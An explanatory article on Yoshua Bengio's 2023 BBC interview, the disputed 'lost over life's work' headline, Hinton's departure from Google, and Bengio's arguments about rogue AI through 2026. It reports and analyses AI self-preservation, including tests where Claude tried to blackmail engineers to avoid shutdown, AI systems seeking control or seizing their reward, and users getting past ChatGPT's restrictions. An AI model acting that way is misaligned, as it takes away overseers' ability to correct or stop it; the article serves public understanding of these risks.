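# Yoshua Bengio's May 2023 BBC interview and the "lost over life's work" headline

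## Bengio, Hinton and the AI debate of spring 2023

On 31 May 2023 the BBC published an interview with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make today's artificial intelligence (AI) possible. Bengio spoke of the emotional strain of the debate over AI's dangers and wanted governments to register and audit the companies that build the most powerful systems. The interview is best remembered for its headline, which said Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. He later denied having said this.

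### Bengio's work and the two dangers

Bengio took up neural networks as a student at McGill University in Montreal in the 1980s, when few computer scientists expected much of them. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells and joined by connections of adjustable strength. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023) describes how developers pass pictures through the network repeatedly while an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the connections until the network gives the right answer. The network can then recognise a cat, for example, without anyone having written a rule for doing so. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, means training networks with many layers of these units on data.

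After a doctorate in 1991 and research posts at MIT and Bell Labs, Bengio joined the Université de Montréal in 1993 and stayed. He also founded Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Some of his work from those years led fairly directly to the chatbots that later alarmed him. In the early 2000s, Bengio and colleagues built a neural network that predicted the next word of a text. In the process, it learned to represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. In 2014, Bengio, Dzmitry Bahdanau and Kyunghyun Cho published a translation system with a mechanism called attention, which let the network weigh how much each word of the original mattered for the next word of the translation. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, are also neural networks trained to predict text, but they are vastly bigger and use attention throughout.

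Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for this research with Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google and Yann LeCun of Facebook (now Meta). The three split $1 million, and the press began to call them the "godfathers" of AI. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) traces the nickname to the award.

Bengio was concerned with the social effects of AI well before 2023. He helped draft the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ethical principles on matters such as privacy and equity that came out of a project at his university in 2018. By the spring of 2023 the debate had moved to larger dangers, including misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, for instance by flooding an election with fake videos. Loss of control is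 when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions, which could happen even if everyone involved meant well. This second worry becomes pressing as researchers approach human-level AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. According to Toronto Life, it had 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI. Google already had chatbots but had not released them. In *The godfather of AI*, written for The Spectator, Lazarus (2023) reports Hinton's explanation that only the leader in a field can hold back like this, and that Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI left Google no choice. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a markedly stronger model.

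Two weeks later, on 29 March, Bengio and hundreds of others signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In this pause letter, the signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time on shared safety protocols. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) states explicitly that they did not want to end AI development. The signatories also wanted independent audits before training, official tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power, and public money for technical safety research. The institute suggested training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model, as a rough measure of how powerful a system is.

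Bengio's name was first on the list. Other signatories included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers* put the early count at about 1,400 signatures from technology leaders. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, put the total above 27,000 after Hinton's departure in May, and it later passed 30,000.

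No laboratory paused. At a press conference after the letter's release, Bengio had warned that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", as Mila reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the harms of existing AI systems, and others complained that the letter amplified a science-fiction scenario at the expense of present problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI extinction risk, considered six months far too little and wanted an indefinite halt.

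The second text of that spring was a single sentence, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. David Krueger, a former student of Bengio's who was then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of another long letter so that more people could agree to it. Bengio and Hinton signed this extinction statement, along with more than 100 other professors of AI and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that a pause would have affected most.

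The drawback of this breadth was that the signatories of the extinction statement committed themselves to nothing in particular. Altman could sign it after criticising the pause letter, and OpenAI could continue exactly as before. Some newspaper writers suspected public relations, or an attempt by established companies to shape regulation in their own favour. That may explain some of the executives' signatures, but it is a poor explanation for those of the professors, many of whom had no company to protect. The BBC's interview with Bengio appeared the day after the statement.

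### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton's departure from Google came between the two texts and did more than any other event to bring the subject to the front pages. Hinton had helped to popularise backpropagation in 1986, and in 2012 he and two students built the image-recognition network that convinced much of the field that deep learning worked. Google bought their small company for $44 million. Hinton then worked part-time at Google for a decade, and by 2023 he was a vice president and engineering fellow. The New York Times broke the news of his departure on Monday 1 May 2023. Hinton confirmed it the same day, having left the week before, according to CNN.

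He also objected at once on Twitter that the newspaper's reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduced the tweet in full.

Hinton gave a more detailed account to Lazarus, who met him ten minutes after the news came out. He called his reasons "complicated" and listed three. He was 75 and finding the technical work harder because it required remembering many fine details. He wanted to say good things about Google, which would be more credible once he had left. He had also noticed that people who work for an organisation censor themselves even when nobody tells them to. The second reason is nearly the opposite of the motive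 he had read into the Times article. According to Brown, Hinton again attributed the decision partly to age and partly to a change of mind about digital intelligence at a conference two days later, and again he did not blame Google.

Press accounts differ on whether Hinton regretted his work. The New York Times reported, in paraphrase, that a part of him now regretted his life's work, and quoted him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not. Fortune (2023) left out "a part of him" the same day, reporting that Hinton "regrets the work he has devoted his life to". Yet Hinton told Lazarus, also on that Monday, "I don't really have regrets." He offered the same excuse and argued that the decision to work on AI "may have turned out to be unfortunate" but was wise when he made it, because until very recently the benefits had looked great and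 certain and the risks distant and uncertain. U of T News' *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023) reports that he denied regret again in October, on the American programme 60 Minutes, citing the technology's potential. Time, looking back on his departure, nevertheless wrote of "his regrets over helping bring that technology into existence".

The Times paraphrase had some basis, since people do not usually console themselves over things they feel easy about. But taken together, Hinton's remarks expressed unease about where the work had led, without admitting that he should have chosen differently given what he knew. That distinction is too long for a headline, so an AI pioneer's regret over his "life's work" was already a news story a month before the BBC ran its headline about Bengio. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) also made a smaller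 error, crediting Hinton with a warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase from the pause letter, which he had not signed.

### What Hinton had changed his mind about

Hinton had worried about AI before, mainly about its misuse in autonomous weapons and fake news. His new concern in 2023 was that machines would become more intelligent than people. "I have suddenly switched my views" on this, he told MIT Technology Review, in a remark that Pringle and many others repeated. He told The New York Times, in remarks that DW relayed, that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He told Lazarus that it was now "maybe 20 years, maybe five years" away.

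Two experiences had influenced Hinton's thinking. First, he was shocked that PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. The second experience came from his own research. Large AI models use enormous amounts of electricity, while a human brain uses less power than a light bulb, so Hinton tried to design AI that learned more like the brain. According to Toronto Life, the brain-like versions used less power but performed worse.

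Hinton came to think that the difference between digital models and brains lay in how they share knowledge. Many identical copies of a model can run on different machines, and each copy can share what it learns with all the others almost at once. A person who has learned quantum mechanics can teach it to someone else only slowly and incompletely. Brown reported that Hinton also pointed out that the models had far fewer connections than a brain but still seemed to know a thousand times as much as any one human. Hinton told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better.

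Hinton had a separate argument for how greater intelligence could lead to loss of control. People will give AI systems goals, and to pursue a goal efficiently, a system has to be able to set its own subgoals, much as soldiers ordered to defeat the enemy decide for themselves where to aim. Because more control helps with almost any goal, a system that is good at choosing subgoals will tend to seek it. If the system is much cleverer than the people overseeing it, it could persuade them not to switch it off. The argument does not require the system to have malice or an instinct for survival.

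The argument does require that a capable system would in practice seek control, and LeCun, for one, denied that intelligence brings any drive to dominate. Hinton's case in May 2023 rested on analogy and general reasoning about goals, and he was open about his uncertainty. When Lazarus pressed him for a probability that AI would wipe out humanity, he used what he called a "very sloppy" version of Pascal, in which someone with two alternatives and very little understanding of either says 50 per cent. That figure is better read as an admission that he didn't know than as an estimate.

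Hinton had said something similar in March, before he resigned, when he told CBS News that it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity. The opinion became front-page news only when he resigned, and Smithsonian Magazine then recalled the March remark. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, told Toronto Life that the effect was a "thunderclap" because people in this debate so rarely change sides. Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, took Hinton to dinner to discuss policy, and advisers to the British prime minister heard him at Downing Street.

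### A professor with nothing to resign from

Bengio could not have made news in the same way, because he had been a university professor for thirty years and no technology company was his main employer. He had advised Microsoft and worked with IBM, as Pringle notes, and in 2016 he co-founded Element AI, a Montreal company. It sold its operations in 2020 to the software firm ServiceNow, where he became an adviser. Giving up an advisory role would probably not have put him on the front page of The New York Times. But he had less reason for the self-censorship that Hinton described, and his name already headed the signatories of the pause letter in March, while Hinton was still at Google.

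The two also differed over what to do. Brown reported that Hinton told his conference audience he wished he had "a nice, simple solution" but did not. Hinton saw no chance of a pause because he believed China would not stop if Western laboratories did. Bengio regarded the pause as a start, to be followed by audits and international talks, and by the end of May he was asking for a register of AI companies. Hinton moved closer to that position in October, when he joined 23 other experts in a letter calling for, among other things, a registry of large AI systems.

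Hinton's resignation from Google gave reporters a specific event to cover and a motive to ask about. By the end of May 2023, Bengio had signed two public statements, proposed a set of regulations and, in the BBC interview, made a few remarks about how the debate felt to people inside the field. The BBC based its headline on those remarks.

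## What Bengio told the BBC and what the headline said

In other outlets' reports of the BBC interview, Bengio talks mostly about the dangers of AI and what governments should do about them, with only a few sentences about his own feelings. The sources used here for the interview are those reports and Bengio's later account, not the BBC's own page. Because the other outlets were quoting the BBC, their reports are better evidence of what the BBC published than of what Bengio said.

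### The interview

Bengio's most immediate fear was that "bad actors" would misuse AI. *Man Who Helped Invent Modern AI Is Now Wracked With Regret*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, quotes him as saying these might be a military, terrorists or "somebody very angry, psychotic". He worried that AI systems could be so easy to program that such people would just ask them "to do something very bad". An army can do great harm without AI, but an angry individual usually lacks the skill and the staff. A capable AI system might supply both, which is presumably why he listed such different people together.

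According to Tech Newsday's *AI pioneer expresses regret for not prioritizing safety during AI advancement* (2023), Bengio also thought that armed forces should not have AI at all. *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*, an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives the development of chemical weapons as one of his examples, but that attribution is doubtful. City AM's *AI ‘godfather’ feels ‘lost’ over life’s work*, a Press Association report and one of the fuller accounts of the interview, attributes the example to the extinction statement instead, though that one-sentence statement does not mention chemical weapons either.

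It is similarly uncertain whether Bengio compared his work to the atom bomb. Landymore writes that Bengio and Hinton both did so in their interviews, but quotes neither making the comparison, and it doesn't appear in City AM's report or Pringle's report for Fortune. Bengio did use a bomb as an image when he spoke to TIME that August, so he may well have used it in May too.

Landymore reports that Bengio also said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness had he known how fast AI would develop. This is a paraphrase, and it describes what Bengio would have done with knowledge he didn't have at the time, which is milder than saying he had chosen badly.

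Bengio wanted governments to register, track and audit the companies building powerful AI, and the people closest to the systems to have ethical training and a kind of certification. Nigel Shadbolt of Oxford University, who chairs the Open Data Institute in London, told the BBC that steps like these would be a good start. According to City AM, he thought the engineering of systems like ChatGPT was "in some sense ahead of the science", because nobody quite knew how to work out their consequences. He also called AI "a huge force for good".

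Bengio thought there was still time to act. "It's never too late to improve," he said, comparing the situation to climate change. People have put a lot of carbon into the atmosphere, and it would be better if they hadn't, but they can still ask what to do now.

### The quotation and the denial

The BBC's headline, as Bengio later reproduced it, was "AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio feels 'lost' over life's work." In British headlines, quotation marks around a single word usually mean that the editor took that word from someone else and wrote the rest as a summary. On that reading, the BBC attributed "lost" to Bengio and added "over life's work" itself.

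Pringle, Landymore and City AM all quote the remark behind the headline as "You could say I feel lost." Pringle and City AM precede it with a sentence in which Bengio says the situation is emotionally challenging for people inside the field. All three then quote his next sentence, which begins "But you have to keep going" and is about engaging with others and encouraging them "to think with you".

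Ten weeks later, on 12 August 2023, Bengio published an essay on his website titled *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. It opens with the headline, which he calls "a statement I never made" to the BBC or any other media. He writes that he "actually said" the situation was emotionally hard for people on the inside, especially if "you've built your career, your identity" on the hope of doing some good for science and humanity, as he had.

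The two versions start with the same ten words, so they are almost certainly records of the same sentence. After "inside", Pringle and City AM both insert "the AI sector" in brackets and end the sentence. Neither marks an omission, so their readers could not have known that Bengio went on to talk about his career and identity. Bengio's own quotation ends after the career clause, and he never mentions "You could say I feel lost" in the essay.

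The two versions don't contradict each other, and each has some support. Pringle paraphrases Bengio as telling the BBC that his direction and identity were no longer clear to him. The word "identity" doesn't appear in the quotation she prints, but it does appear in Bengio's longer sentence, so some form of the career clause had probably reached the press by 31 May. He is therefore unlikely to have added the clause in August to improve the record.

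Bengio probably did say "You could say I feel lost", though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of outlets that quote it. Pringle and City AM share even the bracketed words, so both probably copied the same text, and their agreement adds little to the BBC's report. But a broadcaster is unlikely to invent a six-word quotation, and Bengio wrote a whole paragraph to correct the record without disputing this one.

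If so, his denial is accurate but incomplete. Nobody has produced a quotation in which he says he feels lost over his life's work. But a reader who knows only the essay would probably conclude that the BBC made up even the word "lost", and the other reports give no reason to think so.

The full recording would settle the wording and show whether the career clause came directly before "You could say I feel lost". If it did, the BBC had a fair reason to connect the feeling with the work. The recording would also show what the interviewer had just asked. "You could say" is a natural way to accept a word that somebody else has offered, and if the interviewer said "lost" first, the word is weaker evidence of Bengio's state of mind.

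### From "lost" to "regret"

Within a day, the press moved from saying that Bengio felt lost to saying that he regretted his life's work. A person may feel lost simply because the world has changed faster than expected. Feeling lost over one's life's work is more specific and means being unsure what that work was for or where it is leading. Even that does not imply regret, which involves wishing that one had acted differently.

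Business Post kept to the mildest version in its headline, *‘I feel lost’*, but made the remark firmer by dropping "You could say". City AM also reported in its text only that Bengio felt lost, without using the phrase "life's work". In its headline, however, City AM wrote that he felt lost over his life's work "after experts warn it could lead to extinction of humanity", where "it" can only mean his life's work. Bengio had signed the extinction statement himself, so the headline makes him sound shaken by a warning he had helped to issue.

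Pringle's article appeared at 6:47 a.m. New York time on the day of the BBC's report. According to its headline, Bengio "says he has regrets over his life's work", but in the text Pringle wrote, more carefully, that he was questioning that work. The article's opening is also imprecise, because it describes all three "godfathers" as warning the industry to slow down, although LeCun rejects any delay later in the article.

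The gap between headline and text is widest at Futurism. Bengio is "wracked with regret" in the headline, but Landymore describes him in the first sentence as "starting to feel a little blue". Editors often write the headlines for reporters' articles, which may explain the mismatch. The Batch wrote at the top of its item that Bengio "expressed regret over his life's work", then described him further down as "questioning the value" of it. The regret in Tech Newsday's headline is only about not having put safety first, but that headline still looks like Landymore's conditional remark with the condition left out.

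None of these outlets quotes Bengio using the word "regret" or any close equivalent. They probably applied to him what had been reported about Hinton. The Batch called Bengio "another" pioneer who had expressed regret, Landymore wrote of Hinton's "similar personal reckoning", and Tech Newsday reported that Hinton had expressed regret for his contributions to the field. The report of Hinton's regret was itself doubtful, because it was largely a newspaper's paraphrase.

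Bengio's denial in August did little to change this. Hinton objected to the Times article the day it came out, but Bengio's correction came ten weeks after the story, at the start of a long essay about the psychology of AI researchers. Information Age's *Yoshua Bengio*, a later profile, treats the headline as something he told the BBC. In September 2024 the Canadian radio programme The Current still titled an episode *Does Yoshua Bengio regret helping to create AI?*

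### What Bengio says he meant

Bengio explains in the essay that he was changing his mind about "something very personal". He had begun to doubt whether his work "in its current trajectory" fit his values. He meant the race to close the gap between the best existing AI and human-level intelligence. AI is dual-use, meaning it can serve good or harmful ends, and he was no longer sure that closing the gap would benefit humanity in the present state of society.

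This explanation is the best evidence of what he meant, because only he can know. But he wrote it after ten more weeks of thought, and he had a headline to rebut. By his account, he doubted where the research was heading. Someone can have that doubt and still be glad of the research already done.

However, Bengio did have doubts about his past work. In the same essay he writes that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the dual-use nature of his science for most of his career. Later in August, he told TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* how hard it was to realise that work meant to be a great thing "may actually be catastrophic". He said it was as if "you'd been acting well all your life" and then learned that you had been building a bomb. "All your life" is closer to the BBC's "life's work" than to "current trajectory". He is therefore unlikely to have objected to the headline for being too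 bleak, since he said something bleaker within weeks of denying it.

The phrase "over life's work" is therefore a defensible summary of Bengio's mood, but it misreports what he said. The BBC could have avoided most of the trouble by quoting the clause about his career in full, which is less catchy than "lost" but explains why the situation was hard for him in particular.

The case for regret is weaker. In the quoted parts of the interview, Bengio comes closest to expressing it in his comparison with climate change. If the carbon stands for AI research, he was saying that it would have been better if people had done less of it. But he said "we", his point was about repair, and an analogy doesn't have to hold in every part. People who burned coal before anyone understood the climate can agree that burning less would have been better without blaming themselves for what they burned.

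In a Bloomberg interview on 4 June 2026, which the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI published as *AI Scientist Bengio* (2026), the interviewer asked Bengio directly whether he regretted the work he had done years ago. He did not answer yes or no. He said that he should have seen earlier that he and his colleagues were building something that could become extremely powerful and that they did not know how to control. When the interviewer suggested that it now felt too late, he disagreed, as he had in 2023, and talked about using AI to design drugs and battery materials. He blames himself for seeing the danger late, which is consistent with the remark about safety and usefulness that Landymore reported but much milder than being "wracked with regret" over a life's work.

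## How Bengio came to fear the results of AI research

Bengio changed his mind between the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and late May 2023. He published several posts on his website during those months and soon after, so readers can compare what he thought at the time with what he later remembered. His main argument about loss of control was already online when the BBC's report appeared.

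### Before ChatGPT

Bengio had known for about a decade that some researchers feared losing control of AI. His student David Krueger was one of them. In 2019 Bengio also read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which Stuart Russell warned that an advanced AI might not do what people intended. In the August 2023 essay, Bengio writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not taken in what it meant for him and his career. He still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

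He was calm mainly because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In that case, society would enjoy the benefits long before it faced the danger. The eventual systems would probably work quite differently from existing ones, so it seemed too early to design safety measures for them. The systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened.

In April 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, reminded Bengio that in 2019 he had apparently called such worries "ridiculous" in The New York Times. Bengio thought he had meant the time-travel scenario of the *Terminator* films. But he admitted that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far off. He was working to make AI smarter, and he wanted to feel good about his work.

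### The winter and spring of 2023

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for failures and found some. But within a month or two he had concluded that the best AI systems had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. They were still weak at deliberate reasoning. In March, GPT-4 was visibly better at it, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data.

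His own research made this more alarming. For over two years he had been working on a way to train large neural networks that might give them the reasoning ability they lacked. If it worked, his research could soon help close the gap to human-level AI.

In the August essay he estimated with 90 per cent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a post of 24 June, he had given the same range for superhuman AI with 95 per cent confidence, and said his earlier range was 20 to 100 years. He published no calculation behind any of these figures, so they are best read as a rough judgement that the danger had moved from his grandchildren's old age to their childhood or youth.

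In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the US Senate that July that Hinton and LeCun had also shortened their forecasts. LeCun remained unworried, so a shorter forecast was not enough to cause alarm.

Bengio's first public explanation was more cautious than his later ones. In his April 2023 post *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he defended signing the pause letter. A system passes this test when people talking to it can't tell it from a human. Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. But he was mostly worried about misuse, especially political disinformation, and about too much power in a few hands. He thought it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous. He described AI that does harm against its programmers' intentions as a longer-term risk, hard to predict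 but worth studying.

He also distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He argued that distant risks are more uncertain and that harm to people alive today is more tangible. This post is better evidence than the August essay of his state of mind that April, because he wrote it before he knew what he would conclude.

Bengio then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to build a controllable AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal on its own. A program called Auto-GPT had just shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent.

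### The rogue AI argument

On 22 May 2023, nine days before the BBC's report, Bengio published *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. He did not think any such system existed yet.

The argument starts from two hypotheses. The first is that a machine can have human-level intelligence because the brain is a biological machine. Anyone who rejects this has to believe in a supernatural ingredient or hold that intelligence depends on the material that does the computing. The second is that a computer able to learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could read the whole internet and its copies could pool their experience, an advantage that had also struck Hinton. Bengio allowed that the brain has evolved learning tricks that AI still lacks.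 But a brain runs on about 12 watts, while the processors used to train a leading language model draw about a million, so engineers may be able to try designs that need more power than evolution had available.

Bengio draws three claims from these hypotheses. The first is that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals autonomously. Researchers can already train goal-directed systems through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The second is that such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. Bengio imagines people asking it to fix climate change without telling it clearly enough what counts as harm, so it designs a virus that kills much of the population. The third is that someone could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as researchers know the principles of superintelligence,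 since nobody has yet found a reliable way to give an AI the right goals.

All of this concerns what could happen. The second claim is nearly true by definition, because a system that is cleverer than everyone and not guaranteed to act well could act badly. Bengio's case that catastrophe is likely enough to worry about depends on the second half of the post, where he describes how a rogue AI might come about.

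The fastest way to get a rogue AI is for somebody to build one deliberately. People driven by hatred or psychosis have so far rarely had the means to harm humanity as a whole, and a public recipe for rogue AI would give them the means. The safeguards of the time did not reassure Bengio, since users had gotten around ChatGPT's restrictions on racist and violent speech within a few months. This scenario needs the fewest assumptions about how AI behaves, because a human supplies the harmful goal. It also connects the rogue AI argument to the misuse that had worried him in April.

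People could also build a rogue AI by accident, if a system chose harmful subgoals of the kind that worried Hinton. A military AI with orders to destroy an enemy's computer networks might treat people as obstacles. A system might also learn to cheat by taking control of its own reward, and then do whatever keeps the reward coming. Bengio compares this to corporations. Society lets them pursue profit within the law because this usually produces useful goods, but some find loopholes, and some lobby to change the law.

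Competition makes such accidents more likely. Companies and armies will tend to keep and copy the systems that perform best, much as natural selection favours fitter animals. Bengio expected more autonomous systems to perform better, so the world could gradually end up with dangerous AI that nobody chose.

### Three objections

Bengio partly accepts LeCun's objection that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate. In the May post he wrote that evolution had to give animals a survival instinct and that designers should avoid giving AI one. He also proposed a safe kind of AI with "no agency at all", only a scientific understanding of the world, which would be possible only if intelligence can exist without ambition.

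The two disagree about systems that do have goals. In July 2024, after many debates with LeCun, Bengio replied to sceptics in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. A few people might give an AI the goal of preserving itself because they would welcome its rule. A system with an ordinary goal might resist being switched off because being off would stop it reaching that goal. A system that had seized control of its reward would have a reason to defend that control. None of these cases requires a lust for power, so LeCun's point does not refute Bengio's argument.

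By 2026, some experiments also supported Bengio's side. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Because it did so only in some test scenarios, the result is good evidence that such behaviour is possible but poor evidence of how common it would be in ordinary use. According to Goldman, LeCun does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

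The second objection is harder to answer. When the Center for AI Safety summarised the May post in its newsletter, one reader pointed out a missing step. A rogue AI would have to overpower a future humanity aided by other very capable AI systems, not just the humanity of 2023. Another reader replied that AI able to improve AI might advance so quickly that no defences would be ready. This reader also doubted that a safe system, which must operate within limits, could keep ahead of an unrestricted one.

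Bengio agreed in the June FAQ that AI could help detect new pathogens or stop cyberattacks, but said that somebody would first have to build AI that was both capable and safe. He was most afraid of a sudden jump, in which one group finds a better algorithm and builds a system that no other can match. If several safe systems of similar strength already existed, he thought they should help to counter a rogue one. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether progress is gradual or sudden, which Bengio did not claim to know.

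The FAQ also contains a formula that makes the importance of defence clear. Bengio asks experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and its laws do not change:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
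- D: if B or C happens, existing defences still prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then approximately

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle term is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. If, for illustration, A, B and C each have a probability of 50 per cent, the risk is just under 4 per cent when defences work nine times out of ten and about 19 per cent when they work half the time. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is doubtful because carelessness that allowed one would probably allow the other. It also leaves all the difficult estimates to the reader, but it shows where someone who accepts most of Bengio's premises could still reach a much lower figure.

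The third objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Mannie (2023) reported this criticism for Global News in June 2023, citing examples such as non-consensual pornography, scams and Google's failure to fix an image tool that had labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Bengio replied in the FAQ that one regulatory framework based on human rights should cover all these harms and risks. In 2024 he added that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophe altogether. He found this odd in a democracy, where nobody demands silence about climate change to help the fight against child labour.

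Bengio's record partly supports him, since he had worked on discrimination and the Montreal Declaration long before he worried about extinction. But his comparison with climate change does not fully answer his critics. They worry that newspapers and legislators have limited attention, and addressing that concern requires measurement rather than an analogy. Even if the critics are right about attention, the danger could still be real.

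### The interview and the psychology of denial

Bengio's remarks to the BBC closely followed the May post. His warning about angry individuals condensed a passage in the post about people who might build a rogue AI on purpose. So he had already changed his mind before the interview, which made the change widely known. In the interview he also spoke about how he felt about the change, which the April and May posts had almost entirely left out. The disputed headline then gave him a reason to write about those feelings at length in August.

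In the essay, Bengio tries to explain why intelligent colleagues who share humane values disagree so strongly about AI. Most people want to think of themselves as good and of their work as useful. An AI researcher who accepts that the work could end in catastrophe has to question both, and dismissing the possibility or finding a reassuring argument is less painful. Bengio includes himself in this. He writes that he thought often of his grandchild, then 20 months old, and that on some days he wished he could feel as he had before 2023.

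He also warned that people on both sides, again including himself, might be biased. As an example of how to act under uncertainty, he cites the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 considered whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the probability at about 10 per cent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio argues that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but that decision-makers should prepare as Szilard wanted to.

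By January 2026 he was applying the psychological explanation to AI companies. He told Goldman that competition pushes firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic towards seeing their own work as inherently beneficial, and called this "motivated cognition". That April, Wiblin objected that sceptics can just as easily say that people who fear AI have read too much science fiction or want to believe their safety work is important, an argument he found neither convincing nor fair. Bengio agreed that one has to answer the arguments one by one, and said he had looked for people who could reassure him but had not been convinced.

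Wiblin's objection is a good one. Bengio is credible when he describes his own reluctance, but a researcher can have a selfish reason for believing something that is true. He says he needed a stronger emotion, love for his children, to overcome his wish to feel good about his work, but fear for one's family can distort judgement too. The essay therefore does more to explain why he was late to change his mind than to show that he was right to change it.

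### LawZero and the warnings of 2026

Bengio told Goldman that he had felt "desperate" about AI three years earlier because he had no idea how to fix the problem. The word is stronger than "lost" in the BBC's headline, though he was describing where AI was heading rather than his life's work. His proposed solution was an AI without agency, which he described to Mannie in June 2023 as a system modelled on an impartial scientist. It would answer questions and leave people to act on the answers. Mannie pointed out that a single country, company or person could still build the dangerous kind.

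In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that grew out of Mila, to develop this "Scientist AI". He thinks an ordinary language model can pick up human drives such as self-preservation by learning to predict human text. He also thinks further training, which rewards answers people like, can teach it to please people instead of telling them the truth. A Scientist AI would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would distinguish established facts, such as mathematical proofs, from records of what people have said. If many people say the Earth is flat, the system should conclude that they hold a false belief.

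The Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail. Before another company's AI agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, so that dangerous actions can be blocked. In the longer term, Bengio wants to build agents from the same predictor by asking it which actions would achieve a goal safely. This goes well beyond the 2023 proposal, which relied for safety on the AI having no agency. Bengio believes that the mathematical guarantees carry over to agents, but when he spoke to Wiblin in April 2026, he had not published the mathematics even for the version without agency.

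Bengio suggested that a Scientist AI might be more capable than its rivals. Wiblin doubted this, because companies would then presumably be investing in it. Bengio answered that they did not yet understand his work and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to existing methods. A reader of the interview separately objected that an army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim would probably lose to one whose AI fires the weapons itself. An agentic Scientist AI is meant to close this gap, but the reader could not see how a system trained only to predict would match one trained to act.

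Money was another obstacle. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, and a full-scale system would cost billions. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced joint funding of up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). LawZero will use it to open a Berlin office and secure computing power in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). The funding should pay for serious experiments, but not for a competitor to the largest commercial models.

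In January, Bengio told Goldman that he had become more optimistic "by a big margin". In April he told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, because he now saw a way to prevent loss of control. By September he was again stressing loss of control. In his TIME essay *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), he described recent cybersecurity incidents as "a real-world preview" of it.

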